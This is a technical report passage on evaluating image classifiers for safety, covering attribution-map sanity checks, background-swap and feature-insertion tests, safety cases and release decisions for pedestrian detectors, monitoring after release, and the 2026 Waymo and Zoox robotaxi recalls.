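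Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, did the same. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. People find an outline of the object convincing as an explanation because they expect the object to matter.

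With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values bore no relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the shape of a bird remained visible long after that. With a black reference image, the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to get large values in any network.

This can spoil a comparison with object masks. Suppose an object covers 20% of the image and has a brightness of 0.9, while the rest has a brightness of 0.1. Suppose too that the weights are random, so that gradients are about the same size everywhere. The object's share of the attribution is then:

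(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

In a network that has learned nothing, attribution per pixel is nine times as high inside the mask as outside, which would easily pass a threshold of four times. Before relying on a method, a team should run the whole check on a copy of its network with random weights and make sure the copy fails.

Other researchers have disputed how much the randomisation tests show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. One likely reason is that if every picture has a single object in the middle, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The researchers made pictures with both a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures because its maps highlighted whichever object determined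 the label and looked different for a random network.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also criticises the version that starts from the output layer. A simpler weakness is that a method that produced pure noise would pass, because no two of its maps would be alike.

More recent work examines the map and the calculation behind it separately. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes relevance back along many routes through the network, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures how far these routes differ between two networks. When the researchers randomised the weights of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, its routes became about as different from the original ones as those of two random networks are from each other. Yet the maps from one version of the method kept a rank correlation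 of about 0.45 with the original maps. The calculation depended on the weights, but much of that dependence was lost when the method reduced the calculation to a map. A safety team sees only the map, so the calculation's dependence on the weights offers little reassurance.

An attribution method that fails the check on a team's own images is a poor choice for those images. Passing shows only that the method's map changes when the model's weights change. Results for classifiers may not apply to detectors, which also have to locate objects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to detectors.

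### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular attribution methods can be no better than guessing. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in score between the image and the reference. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own term.

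Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature slightly would change the score. The main theorem has two conditions:

- The type of network must be flexible enough to represent simple functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.
- The reference must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

Under these conditions, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate, so none is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

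A feature can have an attribution of zero even when changing it would change the network's score. Suppose a horse photograph contains a tag at full brightness, and the attribution method compares the photograph with a black reference image. In one network, the tag adds nothing to the "horse" score when it is black, 3 points at half brightness, and nothing at full brightness. The tag's attribution is the difference between its contributions at full brightness and at black, which is zero. The attribution is also zero in a second network that ignores the tag completely. Dimming the tag by half would raise the "horse" score by 3 points in the first network but wouldn't change it in the second.

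The plain input gradient would distinguish these two networks, because it measures the rate of change at full brightness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but it can fail for larger ones.

They also ran experiments on three image collections, with ten trained networks for each. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether they could use the attributions to identify the pixels that had a large effect on the output. All five methods they tried, including the gradient, did about as well as guessing. But a single pixel is far smaller than a hospital's tag, so these experiments provide little evidence about whole regions.

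The theorem covers groups of features, but it describes the worst case and doesn't show how often trained networks behave that way. If black is the reference, it also doesn't cover what would happen if the tag turned black, because the second condition fails. That question matters for spurious features. In the earlier four-pixel example, integrated gradients gave the tag 3 points, exactly what the score would lose without it, but this match depends on the tag having an effect separate from the rest of the picture.

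The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to run the network many times on changed inputs. For one feature, the chance of detecting an effect in n runs is at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change tried, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and L is a limit on how fast the score can change. With δ at 5%, ε at 1% and L at 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can vary in any combination, the number of runs rises to about 20,000. These counts are for searching for an unknown effect. A team that already suspects a tag can start with two runs per image, one with the tag and one without.

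Fel presents EVA as the first attribution method with formal guarantees. It uses verified perturbation analysis, which proves limits on how the output can change when pixels vary within a stated range. Such a proof gives stronger evidence that the attribution map reflects the network's behavior, but the network may still be using the wrong feature.

### What a highlighted region means

A stop-sign detector might respond to the sign's eight-sided shape or to its red colour. In both cases the attribution map would highlight the sign and match the object mask, so the detector would pass the check. But a detector that relied on colour would miss faded signs and mistake red advertisements for stop signs.

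Fel suggests that maps help so little in complex cases because they show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not what the network detects in those parts. His CRAFT method extracts concepts that the network uses and estimates the importance of each. This comes closer to answering the question about the stop sign, though an engineer still has to work out what each concept represents.

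Maps can also fail to reveal a planted fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They scored how closely each network's maps matched an ideal map that highlighted only that feature, with 1 meaning identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as a weak resemblance and scores above 0.75 as a strong one.

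For hand X-rays, gradient maps scored 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag but only 0.21 for the one that relied on the blur. An engineer looking at the second network's map would have little reason to suspect the background.

Even with the tag, the maps were unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues also computed maps for sound networks, which ignored the tag, on images that contained it. The two numbers in each cell below show how closely the maps resembled the ideal tag map, first for networks that relied on the tag and then for networks that ignored it.

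| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. For dogs, its maps barely distinguish the two groups of networks. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

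### What people conclude from maps

Two user studies tested whether people can spot a faulty classifier using attribution maps. In the earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's answers and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

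| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps for the background-reliant classifier did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some recommended it anyway, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than the other faulty classifiers, which gave visibly wrong answers. Testers said they had relied mainly on the answers. This is a problem for an attribution check, which is meant to catch classifiers that give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

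Still, the median fell from 4 to 2 for two of the three methods, which is a substantial effect. With the third, integrated gradients, the sound classifier and the background-reliant one both scored 3.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group about possible spurious features and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in a control condition, only the classifier's answers:

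- SmoothGrad maps.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- A ranking of the training images that most influenced the answer.

| Shown to participants | Not told: sound | Not told: faulty | Told: sound | Told: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
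| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever method they used. Informed participants rejected it only when they used TCAV. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty classifier's median rating by one point in both groups, so its maps gave participants some information, but a rating of 3 would not settle whether to release the classifier.

Experienced engineers might do better, since 99 of the 200 participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning. Engineers would also have more time and could compute more maps. But the results are a good reason to compare maps with object masks by a fixed rule rather than ask a reviewer whether the maps look right.

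When a team already suspects that a classifier relies on a visible feature, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the feature, and for the class that the feature goes with in the training data. With TCAV, they advise testing the feature as a concept against that same class. If the suspected feature is a tag on X-rays of young children, a map for "adult", or for an X-ray without the tag, may reveal nothing.

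### Features missing from the test images

Attribution maps can only highlight what is in the image. If a carmaker films all its test drives in summer, no map will show how the detector responds to snow. Likewise, a hospital that never tags its X-rays could fail to notice that a classifier relies on another hospital's tags.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tried to measure whether a faulty network's maps look odd even on images without the spurious feature. For the tag, the similarity between maps from faulty and sound networks was fairly weak, between 0.32 and 0.42 with gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so the maps did differ. But maps from two sound networks might differ as much, and a developer normally has no sound network to compare with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal a feature that nobody suspects.

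Developers can also manipulate attribution maps, as Adebayo and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. An assessor should therefore compute the maps independently if the supplier would benefit from clean maps.

### Why teams still use maps

Attribution maps have exposed real faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to find a classifier that relied on a photographer's tag, and other researchers used them to find COVID-19 classifiers that relied on side markers. Both groups confirmed the fault by editing images, which removes most of the doubt about the maps themselves.

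Attribution maps are also quick to compute. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that one graphics processor took 0.02 seconds per image for a gradient map, 0.10 seconds for a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and 6.71 seconds for Kernel SHAP. At those speeds, a team could map a development test set of 10,000 images in about 3 minutes with gradients, 17 minutes with relevance propagation, or 19 hours with Kernel SHAP.

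Finally, maps can help a team choose what to test next, as with the striped crossings. This is the best argument for them, and the user studies do not refute it, because a hint can be useful even if most people who see it are unsure what it means. A strange map that leads to a confirmed fault is very useful to a safety team, much more so than a clean map, which many things other than a sound classifier can produce.

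### Tests that change the image

Changing a feature of the image and running the classifier again measures that feature's effect directly. The simplest change is to blank out the object. If a detector still reports a pedestrian after the person is replaced with plain road, it must be responding to something else.

In an extreme case from the 2020 study, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only sky or bamboo, with no animal, the network gave the label paired with that background 97% of the time. It could therefore classify by background alone, but this doesn't prove that it ignored the animals when they were present. Testing that would require pictures of birds in front of bamboo.

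A tester can run that test by swapping the background. Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 images with the usual background, or 95%. The tester cuts out each object and pastes it onto an unusual background, and accuracy falls to 70%. The classifier recognised 260 of the objects only with the usual background and 10 only with the new one. The drop is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 28.

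The error rate has risen from 5% to 30%. If a share q of the images in use have the unusual background, the overall error rate is:

5% × (1 − q) + 30% × q

With an acceptance threshold of 7%, the classifier fails once the unusual background appears in more than 8% of images. If it appears in only 2%, the overall error rate is 5.5%, and an ordinary test would probably miss the problem. A limit on the error rate within each slice of the test images would catch it.

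Some of the drop may come from the pasting, which can leave hard edges or mismatched light. The tester should also paste each object onto a different background of its usual kind. If accuracy on those images is 93%, about 2 of the 25 points come from the editing and 23 from the change of background.

The test can also be reversed by adding a suspected feature. The 2022 study defines a "spurious score" for this. The tester takes images that lack the feature and that the classifier does not assign to the class in question, then adds the feature. The score is the fraction of answers that switch to that class. If a tester pastes the photographer's tag onto 500 pictures that the classifier does not label "horse", and 430 of them become "horse", the score is 0.86. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty above 0.85 and sound below 0.1. Those thresholds suit an experiment but not a safety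 limit, because a tag that changes 8% of answers would still be a serious fault. The tester should also paste on a plain patch of the same size, in case any patch in that corner has the same effect.

Removing the feature tests whether correct answers depend on it, and adding it to other images tests whether it causes wrong answers. The results can differ, because a classifier may recognise a horse without the tag and still call a tagged sports car a horse.

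If editing is impractical, testers can group unedited images by how strongly the feature is present. They might sort pedestrian images by the amount of striped crossing in view, with these invented results:

| Striped crossing in view | Images | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Part | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Most | 300 | 9 | 3% |

The overall miss rate is 7.8%, but the detector misses pedestrians four times as often when the image shows no crossing as when it shows most of one. Comparing real photographs avoids editing faults, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, crossings tend to have better street lighting, so the tester should repeat the comparison using only daylight images. If the difference persists, the stripes are a more likely cause, and editing them out of some images would help to show whether they are the cause.

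All these tests need a suspected feature, or at least a choice of backgrounds. Attribution maps are useful because they can suggest a feature, and testing with an edited image then confirms or refutes the suspicion.

### When the check becomes the target

An attribution check loses much of its value once developers work towards passing it. They can penalise attribution outside the mask during training, keep retraining until a version passes, or choose an attribution method that gives better-looking maps.

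Changing the settings of an attribution method doesn't change the classifier. *Playing the Network Backward* compares settings of its method on a vision transformer, using 565 test photographs. One row of the table is for the standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other is for settings the researchers chose because their attribution maps agreed best with object masks on a separate set of images.

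| Settings | Attribution inside the mask | Score left after removing top-ranked pixels (lower is better) | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 6.97 | 0.17 |
| Chosen for agreement with masks | 71% | 7.48 | 0.73 |

With a pass mark of 65%, the same network would fail with the standard settings and pass with the others. The better-looking maps were worse at identifying the pixels that mattered to the network and changed more when the input changed slightly. According to the paper, such sharpening can remove evidence outside the mask that the network used, which is the evidence a team is looking for in a safety check. The team therefore needs to choose the method and its settings before computing any maps.

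Training towards the check has a similar effect. Suppose 20 of 100 networks rely on a spurious feature. The check flags 12 of them and 24 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 64 that pass, 8 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 12.5%. Now suppose all the developers train their networks to keep attribution inside the mask. If this improves the maps but fixes none of the faults, the check might flag only 2 faulty networks and 4 sound ones. Of the 94 that pass, 18 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 19%.

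The training may well fix some faults, which can make it worth doing, but the maps can't show how many it fixed.

Using the check to decide when to stop retraining creates the same problem more slowly. If a faulty network has a 40% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 92%. The developers then keep the version that passed, as they would with a reused test set.

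The remedy is a separate test that the developers haven't trained the classifier to pass, such as a background swap on images held by an outside tester. The backgrounds should also be new to the classifier. If developers have trained it on pedestrians pasted in front of snow and sand, a good result on snow and sand is weaker evidence than a good result on wet leaves.

### What each check can support in a safety argument

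| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising the weights or labels | The maps depend on the trained network for this kind of image | Whether the maps are correct |
| Comparing maps with object masks | By the chosen method and settings, most of the evidence is on the object | Whether the network uses the right feature of the object, and whether it would cope without its surroundings |
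| Asking people to review maps | Reviewers found no obvious fault in this sample | Faults that reviewers don't expect or can't see |
| Blanking out the object | The classifier rarely reports the object when it is gone | Whether surroundings affect its answer when the object is there |
| Swapping the background | Accuracy holds on the backgrounds tested | Other backgrounds, and effects of the editing |
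| Adding or removing a suspected feature | That feature rarely changes the answer | Features that nobody has suspected |
| Grouping unedited images by a feature | The error rate stays within its limit with and without the feature | The cause of any remaining difference |

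## Deciding on release and watching the classifier in use

Whoever approves a classifier has to judge all the evidence together, because no single check shows that it is safe enough. The safety case sets out that evidence under a main claim and its supporting claims, along with the remaining doubts.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants to release a pedestrian detector for city streets, by day and under street lighting at night. The main claim is that in these conditions the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raises false alarms in at most 0.1% of images.

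In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues identify six points where an argument of this kind needs support. The table restates them as supporting claims, with invented evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The stated operating conditions match the streets where the car will drive | Recordings of ordinary drives | Roadworks and street events change the scene |
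| A 7% miss rate is low enough for the whole car | A calculation from a tolerable collision rate, checked on simulated encounters | On real streets, more frames may fail together |
| The training method produced a suitable model | A development log, attribution maps and background swaps | Spurious features that nobody has suspected |
| The training data are sufficient | Image counts for each slice in the hazard analysis, and a check of the labels | Few images of wheelchair users |
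| The test images are a fair sample and can reveal faults | Outside testers labelled random moments from ordinary drives, and no earlier version has used the set | All the drives took place between April and October |
| The results support the main claim | 48 misses in 1,000 separate encounters (upper bound 6.1%), including 18 in 400 at night (6.6%), and 2 false alarms in 8,000 independent images (0.08%) | Each 95% bound can be too low by chance |

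The carmaker can address some of these doubts by restricting when the system is used. It has no winter images, for example, so it can switch the system off in snow. But it can't control who crosses the road, and the test included only 20 wheelchair users. The detector found all of them, which suggests that it misses fewer than about 14% of wheelchair users but is too little evidence to show that it meets the 7% limit.

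Burton and colleagues also give a condition for judging what a piece of evidence contributes. In simplified form, it is:

E(s) ≥ measurement target ⇒ P(G, given A) ≥ required performance

E(s) is the result measured on a sample s, A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, and G is the detector's guarantee when those assumptions hold. In the example, finding at least 944 of the 1,000 test pedestrians should imply that the detector finds at least 93% of all pedestrians in the stated conditions.

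An assessor can challenge that implication in four ways. The test images may be unable to reveal the relevant faults, or they may not represent the operating conditions. The quantity measured may not reflect the performance the car needs. Finally, the result may not extend to the remaining inputs, where errors can have unknown causes.

Burton and colleagues illustrate the first challenge with a network trained on street photographs. They picked ten of its internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian, then masked that half in 383 test images. The features had been active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians, but after masking this fell to between 5% and 25%. They conclude that the network had learned features tied to particular body parts, which a count of misses wouldn't reveal.

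The experiment gives a good reason to test people whose legs are hidden, for example by a pram, but it doesn't show that the network misses them. In the paper's example picture, the network still finds a woman whose lower half is masked. Counting misses with the legs covered, and again with the head covered, would show whether the network's dependence on legs matters.

The same four challenges make it easier to assess the British Standards Institution's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, written by Hawkins. Its traffic-sign detector is for British roads, but the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers compare the two cameras' characteristics and remove signs that Britain doesn't use. That is a reasonable start, but some British signs may still be missing from the images.

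The example also replaces three safety requirements, on missed signs, false detections and position, with a single requirement that mean average precision be at least 0.90. Hawkins points out that someone has to justify this limit against all three.

In fog, the aim is for the classifier to match a competent human driver. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. To show that this meets the aim, the team would have to find out how far a driver can see at that level.

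### The verdict, and who gives it

The possible verdicts depend on why a detector falls short, as well as by how much.

| Verdict | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Accept | The detector meets every limit, and the remaining doubts are small |
| Accept with restrictions | It meets the limits except in conditions that the car can reliably recognise and avoid |
| Retrain | It fails where more or better training images could plausibly help |
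| Redesign | The camera doesn't capture enough information, the labels are wrong for the task, or retraining has stopped helping |

Suppose the testers also recorded 200 pedestrians in heavy rain, and the detector missed 24 of them, or 12%. The carmaker could accept the detector only for dry weather and light rain. It would then need a reliable rain sensor and a safe response when heavy rain starts during a journey. If it can't provide both, it can't enforce the restriction and should retrain the detector.

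Missing evidence is different from a failed test. With only 20 wheelchair users in the test data, nobody knows whether the detector meets the limit for them, so the release decision has to wait.

The person who decides on release should be accountable for the safety of the whole product and able to delay its launch. An independent assessor should advise that person. The team that ran the retraining loop is poorly suited to decide, because it kept the version that did best on its own data and may have a deadline to meet. After months of work on known errors, its members may also be less likely to notice others. They should still attend the release meeting to answer questions, since they know the detector best.

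Robotaxi companies divide some of this authority internally. At Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, a Field Safety Committee restricts where the cars may drive and a Safety Board decides on recalls, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Separating the two decisions lets the company restrict its cars before it has finished investigating. Because both bodies are part of the company, they don't replace an outside assessor.

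The record of the decision should let a stranger reconstruct it years later. It needs to contain:

- the exact version of the network, its score cut-off, the camera and the software that prepares the images;
- the operating conditions and acceptance thresholds, with their reasons and the date when the team fixed them;
- the results for each slice, including the number of images and the confidence bounds;
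- every earlier attempt at the final test, including failures;
- known weaknesses, and the conditions in which they appear;
- the restrictions, and how the car enforces them;
- who decided, who disagreed and why;
- the events that would reopen the decision.

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a record of known weaknesses and where they occur. In Hawkins's example, a development log also gives the reason for each choice of model and training method.

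### A failure rate or a rigorous process

Engineers disagree about how much a measured failure rate should count in the release decision. Some want it to settle the matter, because a rate relates directly to harm and anyone can check whether the system meets it. They consider careful development only an indirect sign of safety, since a team can follow every procedure and still produce a poor detector.

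For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Aviation therefore relies on how developers specify, write, review and test aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the main guidance, developers trace requirements through to the code and back. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can affect its outcome.

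These methods don't transfer easily to a classifier. No one can trace a requirement such as "find people with prams" to particular weights among millions. Tests that run every line of code also prove little, because the mistakes are in the weights, which come from the data. The code itself is mostly multiplications and additions, and a handful of images may be enough to run all of it.

A rigorous process for developing a classifier has to focus on the data. The team must specify which images it needs, train the people who label them, and keep the final test set away from developers. In Hawkins's example, the labellers learn in advance how to mark partly hidden signs, and other people check a random sample of their work. To use a numerical target, the team needs a threshold based on the harm that errors could cause, a fair sample of the operating conditions, and enough independent images to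 put a tight bound on the error rate.

The argument against numerical safety targets is weaker for a classifier than for a whole aircraft, because a classifier's targets can be tested in a practical number of encounters. Testing a miss rate of 7% takes about 1,000 encounters, and testing a rate of 2 failures in 10,000 takes about 15,000. The argument applies again to a whole car. Showing that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and after each update engineers would have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

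A detector should be released only if it meets its acceptance threshold and was developed and tested through a sound process. Good paperwork should not make up for a missed threshold, and the measured rate means little if the labels are wrong or the developers have tuned the detector to the test.

European law sets no specific accuracy threshold. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies to work out the technical detail.

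Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws. A provider that Article 15 does cover would tell users little by declaring "96% accuracy" without separate rates for misses and false alarms.

### How the rest of the system changes the accuracy required

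A second sensor can make a less accurate camera acceptable. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either reports one. If their misses were independent, the car would fail to detect 0.25% of pedestrians.

Some situations make both sensors fail, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. In the next table, each sensor still misses 5% overall, but some of those misses come from a cause that makes both fail.

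| Share of each sensor's misses with a shared cause | Pedestrians missed by both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| 10% | 70 |
| 20% | 116 |
| 50% | 256 |
| All | 500 |

If only one miss in ten has a shared cause, the two sensors together fail almost three times as often as we would calculate by multiplying their miss rates. Shared causes also limit what a better camera can achieve. Suppose the radar misses 500 pedestrians in 10,000 and the car is allowed to miss at most 50. If the sensors fail independently, the camera can miss 10% of pedestrians and the car will still meet this limit. But if even a better camera cannot detect a tenth of the pedestrians the radar misses, those 50 misses alone reach the limit, and the camera must detect every other pedestrian the radar misses.

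A second network that uses the same camera helps even less. If two networks each miss 5% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, roughly that of the ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier, about 3.1% of cases are missed by both.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines the reports. If it brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both do, it has fewer false alarms but misses more pedestrians, almost 10% for two independent sensors that each miss 5%. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, required both sensors to agree, so its radar could not make up for a pedestrian its camera missed.

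A monitoring channel that works on a different principle from the classifier is less likely to share its errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault in Zoox's robotaxis that, in rare cases, could cause a stopped car to lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox said a separate system detects impacts and alerts staff who guide the cars remotely. That system doesn't need to see the person, but it responds only after a collision.

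A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images can lower or raise the miss rate, depending on how the car responds to a rejection. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians. Sixty of the 1,000 appear in unfamiliar conditions, and the detector misses 30 of those. The monitor rejects the images of 48 of the 60, including 24 that the detector missed. It also rejects 19 ordinary images in which the detector had found the pedestrian.

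| What the car does after a rejection | Pedestrians for whom it neither brakes nor slows | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50 | 5% |
| Slows down until the images look familiar | 26 | 2.6% |
| Treats the road as empty | 93 | 9.3% |

With a 7% limit, the same monitor would be a useful safeguard in one car and make another fail. Slowing down also has a drawback, because the car will do it on empty roads too. The team therefore has to specify the response before the final test and measure the monitor and the response together.

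The acceptable miss rate also depends on whether a human can step in. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the driver reacts to 80% of those, 1% of all pedestrians are missed by both. If the driver comes to trust the system and reacts to only half, that rises to 2.5%, and the detector would have to miss no more than 2% to bring it back to 1%. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped in a confusing place, but they are unlikely to react in time to a pedestrian a second or two ahead.

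### Watching for errors after release

Once a detector is in use, nobody labels its images, so a missed pedestrian goes unnoticed unless other evidence reveals it. Hard braking, disagreement between sensors and complaints from the public all help to find errors. To estimate the miss rate, the operator also needs people to check random moments from the recordings, including those where the detector found nothing. If one moment in 100 shows a pedestrian, finding 1,000 pedestrians means checking about 100,000 moments. Checking only the moments when the radar detected something would take less work, but it would leave out every pedestrian that both the radar and the detector missed.

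Suppose the operator checks 1,000 random pedestrian encounters a month for the detector with the 7% limit. It could agree on these triggers before release:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 56 misses in a month | Investigate, and check each slice |
| More than 70 misses in a month | Restrict the system to conditions where it still meets the limit, or withdraw it |
| One serious failure that other cars could repeat | Restrict the whole fleet in those conditions the same day |
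| The same failure after a fix | Withdraw the system from those conditions until an outside assessor has checked the new fix |
| A new camera, network or operating area | Repeat the acceptance test |

A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would set off the first trigger by chance about twice a year, which is tolerable for a trigger that starts an investigation. It would set off the second trigger in only about 0.2% of months. If the miss rate rose to 8%, the second trigger would have an 87% chance of detecting the rise in the first month.

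The serious-failure trigger is necessary because cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes.

Averages can also improve while a particular hazard gets worse. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. Neither figure measures how the cars behave around roadworks.

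### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

Robotaxi recalls in 2026 show how this works in practice. The companies own the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars can drive. The recall reports describe failures of whole driving systems, not single classifiers, and give no miss rates, but they often distinguish recognition failures from driving errors.

Zoox recalled 105 self-driving cars because their software could fail to detect heavy smoke and respond to it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote operator guided it back out. Zoox had found no other event of this kind. It strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then updated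 all the affected cars on 15 July. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before the recall, the top US road safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

Waymo's flooding recall was different, because the car had detected the hazard. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A lower miss rate would not have prevented this. The car needed a rule for water that might be too deep, and perhaps a better estimate of the depth.

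Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to avoid fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing the final fix for its 3,791 cars when it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

The freeway construction recall involved both kinds of failure. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times without recognising them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

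After this, Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Slowing down is a useful safeguard because it doesn't require the software to identify a construction zone with certainty.

The fix did not stop cars from entering closed freeway lanes. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about the November filings, lists 11 more cases. In eight of them, between 1 October and 6 November, the cars did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November, and Waymo added further restrictions over the next two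 days. Because restrictions can fail, the operator needs to test them as it would any other safety measure.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped using freeways elsewhere in the US. It filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these freeway cases.

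| Recall | Failure | Restriction before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, heavy smoke | Recognition | Stronger measures to avoid fire scenes |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Action | No driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (July filing) | Recognition, action or both | Limits on freeway driving, imposed twice |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (November filing) | At least partly recognition | Narrower operating conditions, then no US freeway driving |

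A second Waymo recall filed on 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic, and it doesn't fit neatly into either category. In May, a car correctly stopped for an officer's hand signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. A classifier that outputs "no officer" for an image in which the officer is hidden is correct, so a test on single images would record no error. Only a test on whole encounters would show that the car failed to retain the instruction.

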